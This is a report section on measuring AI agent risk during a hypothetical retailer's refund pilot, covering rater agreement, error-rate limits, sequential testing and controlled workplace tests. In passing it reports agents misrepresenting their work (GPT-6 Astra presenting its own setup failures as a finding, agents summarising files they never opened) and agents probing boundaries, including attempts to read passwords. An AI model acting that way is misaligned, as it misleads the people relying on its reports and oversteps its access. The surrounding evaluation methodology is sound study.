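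The developers' reasons for their rankings are more informative than the rankings themselves. Fourteen considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt the product, 12 how serious a failure would be in production, 11 legal compliance, and nine what clients or the business wanted. Fourteen also considered how robust the model and tools seemed, and ranked a risk lower if they trusted the model and tools to handle it.

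Some developers ranked a risk higher because they did not know how to fix it. One put leaks of proprietary data first partly because nobody fully understands how to prevent them. This is a sensible way to plan engineering work, but it differs from the schemes in the previous section, which score likelihood and impact. The retailer's payments engineer might rank double refunds near the bottom because payment systems have standard protections against repeated requests, even if double refunds would be frequent and expensive without those protections.

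Effort and responsibility also affect what teams do about a risk. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering effort needed to reduce risks, and 15 described having limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that seemed outside their job. If the retailer asks only its engineers to rank risks, their ranking may reflect which ones they have the time and authority to handle.

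A broad category can also rank first because it covers so much. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners made "core technical performance" their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category combines reliability, robustness and scalability, each of which would presumably have received fewer votes on its own.

### When a panel counts as agreeing

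One way to compare ratings is to give many people the same list of risks and set a rule for what counts as consensus. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered 24 risks that AI poses to society over five years, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. None of the questions concerned a pilot, so the ranking is of little use to the retailer, but the method is relevant.

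The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. Among other things, they rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

A rating counted as consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Suppose 20 employees at the retailer rate the impact of a leaked address, and the median is 4. For consensus, at least 18 must give a score from 3 to 5, and at least 13 must give a 4. If only 12 give a 4, there is no consensus even if everyone else gives a 3 or a 5, because 12 out of 20 is exactly 60%.

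Agreement depended heavily on whether the rating was extreme. Consensus was reached on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, because the most worried experts cannot go above 5, while experts who doubt a 3 can choose a 2 or a 4. Still, the gap is so large that a team should expect the most disagreement in the middle of its own scale. For the retailer, a risk rated there would be close to the threshold for needing controls.

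Saeri and colleagues did not apply the consensus rule to severity. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and so could indicate that a risk would probably be mild but could be terrible. The experts differed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The researchers think disputes over vulnerability are largely factual, so better evidence could settle them, while disputes over responsibility are largely about values. The retailer can use past payment records to help establish how often time-outs occur, but not to decide whether refusing ten honest customers is worse than paying one fraudster.

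The experts saw each other's answers after the first round, so their final ratings were not independent. A Delphi panel is good for finding out what a group believes after discussion. To find out whether a second assessor would have reached the same score alone, the retailer should use the ratings from before the discussion.

The experts also interpreted the risk to the welfare of AI systems in different ways. The harm scale covered only people and their institutions, but some experts rated harm to the AI systems while others rated harm to humans. Better instructions might have removed this disagreement, which had little to do with how large the experts thought the risk was.

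The panel's top concerns also differed from its severity scores. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their top three concerns, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by expected severity. The two rankings come from different sets of experts, since experts scored severity only for risks they knew about, but overreliance would still seem more important to someone who read only the first ranking.

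### How to measure agreement between two raters

Organisations often rely on people to judge how well their agents perform. Of 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers. A team can easily check a coding agent by running tests on its program, but a team with an agent that handles insurance may learn of a mistake only after a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment. Until then, the team has only a reviewer's opinion to go on, so it matters whether other reviewers would agree.

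Raw agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose two clerks read the same 100 trajectories and mark each one that contains a privacy breach. They then read 100 others and mark each one the agent should have escalated.

| | Privacy breach | Should have escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Both clerks say no | 86 | 44 |
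| Both clerks say yes | 2 | 44 |
| Only the first clerk says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second clerk says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Raw agreement is the same in both columns, although the clerks are much better at agreeing on escalation. Each clerk found eight privacy breaches, but only two were the same, so when one clerk found a breach, there was a 25% chance that the other found it too. For escalation, the chance was 44 in 50, or 88%.

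Cohen's kappa brings out the difference by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the privacy column, each clerk says yes to 8% of the cases and no to 92%. If they chose at random in those proportions, both would say yes in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.6%, of cases, and both would say no in 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 85.3%. The clerks agree on 88% of cases, which is barely better, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18. In the escalation column, each clerk says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.88 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.76.

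A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. That level can be hard to reach even on a factual question. When three people sorted the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey by industry, their kappa was 0.64.

Kappa drops when one answer is rare, so it tends to be low for the harms that a careful pilot hardly ever produces. It is therefore best to report the counts as well. From the four numbers in the privacy column, a reader can see that the clerks disagreed about 12 cases and that there were few breaches to agree on, neither of which is clear from "kappa = 0.18" alone.

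Basic kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so a 2 against a 3 counts as much as a 0 against a 3. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more, in proportion to the gap with linear weights or to its square with quadratic weights.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It divides the variation that comes from real differences between the cases by the total variation, which also includes differences between the raters and random noise:

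intraclass correlation = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining variance).

Suppose clerks score the severity of each incident from 0 to 10. If the variance between incidents is 4, the variance between raters is 0.5 and the remaining variance is 0.5, the intraclass correlation is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Now suppose the pilot produces only mild incidents, so the variance between incidents falls to 0.25. The clerks disagree no more than before, but the correlation drops to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the raters are unreliable or that the incidents are similar.

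A second version leaves out the variance between raters and measures only whether they put the cases in the same order. If one clerk scores four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, this version gives 1 and the version above gives about 0.77. A retailer deciding which incidents to investigate first can use the order. If it suspends the pilot after any incident that scores 5, it needs the version above, which penalises the constant gap, because only the second clerk gives a 5.

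### Rating what agents did with office records

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, had people rate the trajectories of real agents in a simulated workplace. They built four sets of office files, based on a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. The files contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records, and the researchers could check the correct response against the records. An agent could list, read and write files, create folders, run simple programs and declare itself finished. Only the agent changed the files.

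The study tested ten language models. In three of the four conditions, the instructions let the agent choose what to do, for example "Do what you want." In the fourth, the agent was asked to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Each combination of model, instruction and workplace was run 15 times, producing 2,400 trajectories of up to 50 steps.

When the agents were free to choose what to do, they read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or chose a task in only 18.7%. When given the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half of them, and they often summarised files they had not opened. A more natural instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing, made little difference for most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked on at least one piece of unfinished business in 87% of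 those runs but left a file that contradicted the records in 35%.

Kozachek and Srivastava therefore see omitted work and documents that contradict the records as the main near-term risks. Omitted work is not listed separately among the ten risks that IBM's developers raised. For the retailer, it would mean refund requests that the agent opens and never resolves, and a register that lists only harmful actions could easily leave these out. The exact rates matter less, because most of the models were small or dated from 2024 and 2025, and the agents had no way to ask anyone a question. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. In a pilot, it could have escalated these cases to a person.

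Seven people rated a sample of these runs. Each had a doctorate in information systems from the authors' university, had written a dissertation on AI in one of the four fields, and had not helped to build the workplaces. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same runs without seeing the human ratings.

In the first round, the raters labelled the types of behaviour in 30 runs. The people and the model agreed with a kappa above 0.9 on four of the nine labels, including exploring the files and ending the run. The raters divided the other five labels into nine more detailed fields, because each label mixed cases that an employer would judge differently. "Boundary probing", for example, covered both a harmless attempt to load blocked software and an attempt to read passwords.

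In the second round, the people gave 348 ratings of 289 runs. The table shows how far they agreed with the model.

| Field | Kappa between people and the model |
|---|---|
| AI misalignment | 0.85 |
| Which types of risk apply | 0.64 |
| Work role that the run concerns | 0.63 |
| Cybersecurity | At least 0.61 |
| Compromise of privacy | At least 0.61 |
| Operational reliability | At least 0.61 |
| Work risk | At least 0.61 |
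| Substance of the agent's output, on a five-point scale | 0.41 |
| System security | 0.30 |

These results measure how well people agree with a model, not with each other. Two people rated the same run in only 59 cases. Their kappa was 0.36 for the substance of the output and 0.12 for system security, both lower than their agreement with the model. If the retailer had a model judge its pilot and the model agreed with the clerks as well as the clerks agreed with each other, the reason could simply be that nobody was applying a clear standard.

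The higher scores in the table may also be somewhat inflated. After the rating, Kozachek and Srivastava revised parts of their instructions using the same sample and ran the model again, and agreement on work roles rose from 0.50 to 0.63. They describe the final figures as a calibration, and agreement might be lower on a new set of runs.

The kappa of 0.12 for system security could mean that the raters had different ideas of what counts as a security problem. It could also mean that there were few such problems among the 59 runs, as in the clerks' privacy column. The low value is a reason to look at the disputed runs before concluding that people cannot judge security.

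Agreement on the substance of the output was weak, so the researchers decided to check files against the records instead of rating their quality. Their university used the same approach to choose a model to advise applicants. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive of the ten models, because none of the files the model wrote in the test contradicted the records or was empty boilerplate.

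### Two assessors with the same evidence

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tested how closely two assessors agreed when scoring security controls. The study covered KServe and vLLM, two open-source projects for running AI models, and did not involve agents. Each assessor independently scored 15 controls per project from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Both had to use the same version of each project and consult only files on an agreed list.

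The two gave identical scores in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Kappa was 0.41 unweighted, 0.58 with linear weights, and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

In the published scores, the assessors differed by an average of 0.43 of a level. Shuffling each assessor's scores at random would give an expected gap of 1.04, and 1 − 0.43 ÷ 1.04 gives the linear kappa of 0.58. Squaring the gaps first gives an average of 0.50 against an expected 1.84, which produces the quadratic kappa of 0.73. The quadratic figure is higher because only one disagreement exceeded one level, and squaring gives small gaps little weight relative to the large ones expected by chance. Reporting only the 96.7% would give a very different impression of the same 30 pairs than reporting only the 0.41.

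Neither assessor was consistently stricter. The first gave the higher score in five of the 12 disagreements and the second in seven. They agreed on six controls for both projects, including whether the project fixed the versions of the software it depended on and whether it published a list of its components. The three controls they disagreed on for both projects were vulnerability scanning, incident response plans, and the published codes that let users check that a release is genuine.

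Huang and colleagues found that disagreement was most common where a document described a control but no file showed it in operation. For example, a team may state on its security page that it scans its code for weaknesses. One assessor gives credit for the statement, while the other looks for the automated scan, doesn't find it and gives a 0. The refund agent could cause the same disagreement. If the policy requires staff to review every refund above $50, an assessor who reads the policy will score the control higher than one who looks for the setting that blocks the payment and doesn't find it.

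The researchers seem to understate how much such differences could affect their framework's results. They suggest the differences are unlikely to dominate because nearly all are within one level. But the framework rates an attack as most feasible whenever a core defence scores 0, so the step from 0 to 1 can change the outcome. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. TrustX's tiers are similarly sensitive, since a single 3 can put an agent in the top tier.

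The study also did not test whether its two assessors would agree on impact, which is half of a typical risk grid. Huang and colleagues gave every attack the same impact score because they could not know how each organisation would use the software. When people do disagree about impact, the researchers recommend recording a range and using the higher figure in reports to management. An impact of "2 to 5" would at least show the retailer's managers that there was disagreement.

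### Does inspectable evidence help?

Some evidence suggests that people agree more about risks they can check than about those that depend on values. The most reliable ratings of agents were of plain descriptions of behaviour. In an earlier test of the labels used by Kozachek and Srivastava, four people sorted agents' actions with a multi-rater kappa of 0.88, far above the 0.36 for ratings of how substantial an agent's output was. The two security assessors also had the most trouble deciding how much a written promise was worth.

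Agreement was not always higher on technical or factual questions. People and the model agreed closely on AI misalignment (kappa 0.85), which sounds like one of the more philosophical fields in the table. They agreed least on system security, which sounds technical. For both projects, the two assessors also disagreed about whether a project's files included the codes for checking a software release, partly because a team can publish them in different places.

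Kozachek and Srivastava ran the most direct test of whether raters agree more when a judgement is broken into parts, and found that they agreed less. They replaced the five-point rating of substance with a count of ten particulars that a rater could check, then converted both versions to the same three levels to compare them. Kappa was 0.35 for the overall rating and 0.22 for the checklist. Raters can differ on each of the ten particulars, so breaking a judgement into parts does not guarantee more agreement.

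These studies suggest that raters agree well about what an agent did, but less well about how good or important it was. They also suggest that a security control is easier to score when a specific file shows that it works. They do not support a list of risks that assessors reliably score alike, because each study used its own definitions and only two measured how far independent raters agree about risks or controls. None of the studies had several people independently rate the risks of one agent during a live pilot.

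The retailer could fill that gap for its own agent with little effort. Two clerks would separately read the same trajectories, including a random sample and every case that led to a complaint or an alert. For each one, they would answer a factual question, such as whether the reply contained another customer's address, and then score the severity. If they disagree about the address, one of them has missed something or the question is unclear. If they agree that the address was there but one scores the leak 2 and the other 5, reading more trajectories won't help, and someone with authority over the pilot has to decide how severe a leaked address is.

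## What a pilot of a given size can show

Once the clerks agree on what counts as a severe error, the retailer can count how many the agent makes. Suppose the agent makes none in the pilot's 600 cases. The retailer still has to work out how high the agent's severe error rate could be, because the agent will handle 20,000 cases a month after full rollout.

### The limit after a clean pilot

Let *p* be the agent's true rate of severe errors, and assume that the cases are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each case is free of severe errors with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* cases are free of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean pilot would be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean pilot would happen only 5% of the time:

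(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The table applies the exact formula, and its equivalent for one or two errors, to the refund agent.

| Severe errors in the pilot | 95% upper limit on the rate | Severe errors a month at that rate |
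|---|---|---|
| 0 in 59 cases | 5% | About 1,000 |
| 0 in 600 cases | 0.5% | About 100 |
| 1 in 600 cases | 0.8% | About 160 |
| 2 in 600 cases | 1.05% | About 210 |
| 0 in 30,000 cases | 0.01% | About 2 |

To show that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the retailer would need about 30,000 cases without one. That is six weeks of work at full volume, which is too much for a pilot. An agent that makes a severe error once in 1,000 cases would have a 55% chance of getting through the 600-case pilot without one, and would then make about 20 a month at full volume.

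After a single error, a pilot needs many more cases to show that it meets a given target. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers that learn by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For the retailer's target of 0.5% at 95% confidence, one severe error raises the requirement from about 600 cases to about 950.

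*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) points out that people easily misread these limits. Taneja and Weber work at Pheo, which makes software for approving or blocking agents' actions. After ten clean runs, the upper limit of 25.9% is the highest failure rate that the runs cannot rule out, not the chance that the next run fails. If every rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The same calculation after 600 clean cases gives 1 in 602, or about 33 severe errors a month. The retailer should make sure it could survive 100 a month, even though it would expect fewer.

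The limit also applies only to the overall mix of cases. If 30 of the 600 refunds were for more than $500, the retailer has 30 clean cases of that kind, and the limit for them is nearly 10%.

A percentage is of little use here without a count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not show that nothing happened unless the report also gives the number of trials and how the figure was rounded. Two severe errors in 600 cases round to 0%, but they double the upper limit on the error rate compared with no errors.

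### Similar cases and repeated runs

Real refund requests are not independent. Suppose the 600 cases come from 30 promotions with 20 requests each. If the agent misreads the terms of one promotion, it may get many of those 20 requests wrong, so the twentieth request adds less information than the first. The usual correction is

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor (known as the design effect) is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 600 cases count as about 207, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to about 1.4%, or nearly 290 severe errors a month.

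The correction can be small. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a measured design effect of between 1.00 and 1.16 for tasks that a program generated separately. At 1.16, the retailer's 600 cases would still count as about 517. Customers' requests probably cluster more than those tasks, because they share products, promotions and delivery problems. If the retailer has seen no severe errors, it can't measure the correlation between them, but it can check whether minor errors come in groups and use that as a rough guide.

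Running the same case again adds even less. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its 10,140 runs, with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points. About 610 independent runs would have given the same precision, so running each task 20 times gave only slightly more precision than running each once would have.

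Repeated runs of the same task show whether an agent is consistent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer service agents in simulated shops and airlines, introduced a measure of this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*.

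If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Another agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also succeeds in 90% of runs, but its pass^8 is 90%. An evaluator can't distinguish the two agents from the average alone, and they need different remedies. For the second, the retailer could find the kind of request that always fails and send it to a clerk.

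Current agents' failures seem to be concentrated in particular tasks, but agents also sometimes fail on tasks they can do. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If every run had had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so on about 0.03%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. It would have been 2% if every run had had the same independent 61% chance of success.

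The retailer cannot measure pass^k in a live pilot because it pays each refund only once, but it can by replaying past cases. Few customers need the agent to succeed eight times, so the measure matters mainly for fairness, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

### Easy cases and persistent attackers

Teams often begin a pilot with simple requests, which is sensible for safety but makes the measured error rate too low. Suppose 90% of requests are simple and lead to a severe error 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% are complicated and lead to one 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.59%, or 118 severe errors a month. If the pilot includes only simple requests, the retailer measures 0.1%. Making the pilot fifty times larger would make that estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the errors on complicated requests.

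An agent's success rate can differ greatly between kinds of work. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of runs on retail tasks but only 8.3% on car insurance tasks. The newer Claude Opus 5 still ranged from 80.7% on retail to 50.0% on travel bookings. The retailer should draw its pilot cases at random from all the requests it plans to hand over. It can oversample complicated cases if it measures each kind separately and weights the rates by each kind's share of normal traffic.

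Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of attackers, who choose their own cases and can try again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examined what a record of no successes implies about an AI agent's chance of completing a dangerous multi-step task over many attempts. Evaluators often test such tasks one step at a time. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests of each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

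The same arithmetic could apply to a fraudster who has to get four things past the refund agent, such as a false identity and a new bank account. The retailer would be much safer if a failed attempt closed the request and forced the fraudster to start over. Even then, the calculation assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this.

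### Weekly checks

Managers usually check the results before a pilot ends, and each check gives an unacceptable agent another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the retailer will accept an ordinary error rate below 5%, looks at 100 new cases each week for six weeks, and plans to expand after the first week with no more than one error. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 5% has a 3.7% chance of passing in any given week and about a 20% chance of passing at least once in six weeks. If the retailer pooled all the cases so far at each check, the chance would still grow, but more slowly because the results would overlap.

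Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe the same habit at Netflix. Engineers running canary releases wanted to catch faults early, so they repeatedly applied statistical tests that are valid only when applied once. More frequent checks can greatly increase the rate of false findings. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports that in 2,000 simulated comparisons of game-playing agents with no true difference between them, stopping at the first favourable check produced a false finding in 61%.

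A less obvious version of the mistake is to restart the count after every error and wait for 598 clean cases in a row, the number for a 0.5% limit. Any agent that usually succeeds will eventually produce such a run. By Taneja and Weber's formula, an agent that fails in exactly 0.5% of cases needs 3,807 approvals on average to produce one, which the retailer would reach in less than a week at full volume.

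A sequential test solves the problem by allowing for any number of looks. For the 5% target, the retailer could use one that compares an unacceptable error rate of 5% with a good one of 1%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each correct case, multiply the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042.
3. After each error, multiply it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2.
4. Conclude that the error rate is below 5% if the score ever reaches 20.

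If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the rate is higher, the score tends to shrink. A score with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same principle, under the name e-process, for audits in which the auditor also chooses new test cases during the audit. In tests of a related method, Bhardwaj and colleagues found false approvals in at most 4.7% of cases, under the 5% they had allowed.

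Being able to check the results at any time requires some extra cases. The score reaches 20 after 73 correct cases without an error, and each error adds about 39 more. A single check at the end would need 59 cases without an error. A similar test for severe errors, comparing rates of 0.5% and 0.1%, would need 747 cases without one, more than the whole pilot. The retailer should also set a maximum length, because a test that ends only on success could run forever. For this reason, Lindon and colleagues added a second stopping rule that ends a canary release once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

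The retailer can still halt the agent after a bad result. Checking results often and stopping readily may end a good pilot unnecessarily, but it doesn't make a false approval more likely.

### Errors that reviewers catch

Suppose the agent gets 4% of refunds wrong and the clerks who approve its proposals catch 90% of the errors. In 600 cases, the agent makes about 24 errors, the clerks stop about 22, and about two reach customers. The retailer sees a harm rate of 0.4%, equivalent to 80 cases a month at full volume. When review ends, the harm rate rises to 4%, or 800 cases a month, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

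The retailer keeps the agent's original proposals so that it can see which errors the clerks caught. Missed errors are harder to find. To estimate how many there are, the retailer can add 50 deliberately wrong proposals to the clerks' queue, with the payments blocked, and count how many they reject. If they reject 45, their catch rate is about 90%, although that result is consistent with anything from 78% to 97%. The 22 errors they caught in real cases would then suggest a total of 23 to 28.

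Taneja and Weber acknowledge this problem in their own product, which lets the agent act alone after a run of consecutive approvals. Because a person approved each action, a clean record may reflect a good reviewer more than a good agent, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to separate the two from that record alone. A record of rejected proposals helps, but it ends at the clerk's correction, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done after a wrong payment went through. The agent might have noticed and recovered the money, or it might have paid again. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that logs collected under a strict control cannot by themselves show what would happen under a looser one.

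Replacing the clerk with a second AI agent may not help much if both use the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of one small model, with the second continuing the work of the first. When at least one of them failed, both failed 90% of the time. The first copy may have caused some of these shared failures by passing on bad work, but the failures also overlapped heavily when the agents worked separately. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it.

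The clerks' judgements can also help the retailer decide which cases no longer need review. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) developed a method for systems in which one AI component produces an answer and another scores it. The organisation chooses several possible rules, each with a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. Experts then judge the answers that each rule would release. For each rule, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the tolerated level. It keeps the rules for which this probability is low enough and picks the one that releases the most answers.

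The method has to correct for trying several rules at once, because one of them may look good by luck. If the retailer tests ten refund ceilings against an error rate of 5%, the simplest correction raises the number of clean cases needed for each from 59 to 104. *READY or Not* (2026) instead freezes a single threshold before checking it on held-out cases.

Cho and Sun tolerated an error rate of 5% on questions about financial reports. As expert judgements accumulated, they raised the share of answers released without review from 2.5% to 24.2%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Experts still had to handle three quarters of the questions, so the saving was modest. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores, either exceeded the tolerated error rate or released at most 1.3% of answers.

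The number of cases needed depends heavily on how far the agent's true error rate is below the limit. With a limit of 5%, an agent with a true error rate of 1% has an 87% chance of passing a test of 124 cases. An agent with a rate of 4% is also below the limit, but would need around 2,700 cases for an 80% chance of passing. An acceptable agent can therefore fail because the pilot was too small.

### Forecasting events too rare for the pilot

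Simply counting failures does not distinguish a request that nearly caused a disaster from one that never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each request will trigger the unwanted behaviour. They sample many responses to the same request or, in some cases, read the probability of a particular response directly from the model. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

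For example, suppose the riskiest of 10 requests triggers the behaviour 1 time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 100 does so 1 time in 1,000. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, the logarithm of the probability is multiplied by a constant factor, here 3/4, each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest of 1,000 requests would then trigger the behaviour about 1 time in 180, and the riskiest of 10,000 about 1 time in 50. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

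The forecasting method was tested mainly on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models released in 2024. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

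The retailer could replay its 600 requests 500 times each against an imitation payment system and look for the ten requests most likely to cause a severe error. Extending the trend to 20,000 requests would be a smaller extrapolation than going from 900 to 90,000. But if the forecast were ten severe errors a month and could be off by a factor of ten, the actual number could be anywhere from one to 100. The 300,000 runs would also be expensive, and 500 runs per request might produce no severe errors, leaving no data for fitting the trend.

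The forecast also assumes that future requests resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of request changes or when attackers adapt to the model, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their samples. Most of their tests were of single responses, so an agent that takes 40 steps with several tools may not follow the same pattern. For the retailer, the method is probably most useful for finding the riskiest requests, which someone can then read.

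### When a small pilot is enough

A small pilot can be enough when each error costs little and staff can undo it. Few organisations could start using an agent if every pilot had to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Suppose a retailer's agent may pay at most $50 per refund. After 29 refunds without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 10%, which could cost $100,000 a month at full volume. But the pilot only has to justify the next stage. If that stage covers 500 refunds, the loss at that rate is at most $2,500, and less if the retailer pays in store credit that it can cancel.

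Taneja and Weber propose a similar scale. An organisation tolerates a 10% failure rate for low-consequence actions, such as editing documentation, and lower rates for more serious ones. Organisations could reasonably choose different tolerances.

Earlier tests can also reduce the number of pilot cases needed, but only to the extent that they resemble real use. Suppose the agent has already handled 2,400 replayed cases without a severe error. If the retailer counts them in full, it has 3,000 clean cases and an upper limit of 0.1%. If it counts ten replayed cases as one live case, it has the equivalent of 840, and the limit is 0.36%. The retailer can't tell from the data before the pilot which figure is right, so it should at least calculate both.

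These arguments are much weaker for irreversible harm. A $50 ceiling does not limit the harm if the agent sends a customer's address to a violent former partner, and Taneja and Weber would not accept any number of clean runs as grounds for letting an agent take irreversible actions unattended. To reduce that risk, the retailer would do better to block the agent's access to other customers' addresses than to collect another 600 clean cases.

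## What controlled tests add to a pilot

In a live pilot, the retailer sees each request handled once, by one version of the agent, and may wait weeks to learn whether a refund was right. In a controlled test, the retailer chooses the cases, works out the correct answers beforehand, and can rerun the cases with a different model or rule for human review. It can also create situations it would not want to wait for in live use, such as bad behavior spreading among hundreds of agents.

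### Why organisations test on their own work

The retailer needs its own tests because it can't count on a public benchmark to show how well a model would handle refunds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

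Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test, held in October. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models perform at work. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the benchmark. On Epoch's tasks, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit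 too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A refund agent would make the same kind of mistake if it couldn't open a customer's photo and concluded that the parcel was undamaged.

In the October round, output from the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading checklist. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. Similarly, if the retailer graded each refund on ten items, an agent that got nine right every time but never checked the bank account would score 90% without completing a single refund properly. Epoch found the results for individual tasks more useful than the average. It now partly automates basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Claude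 Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

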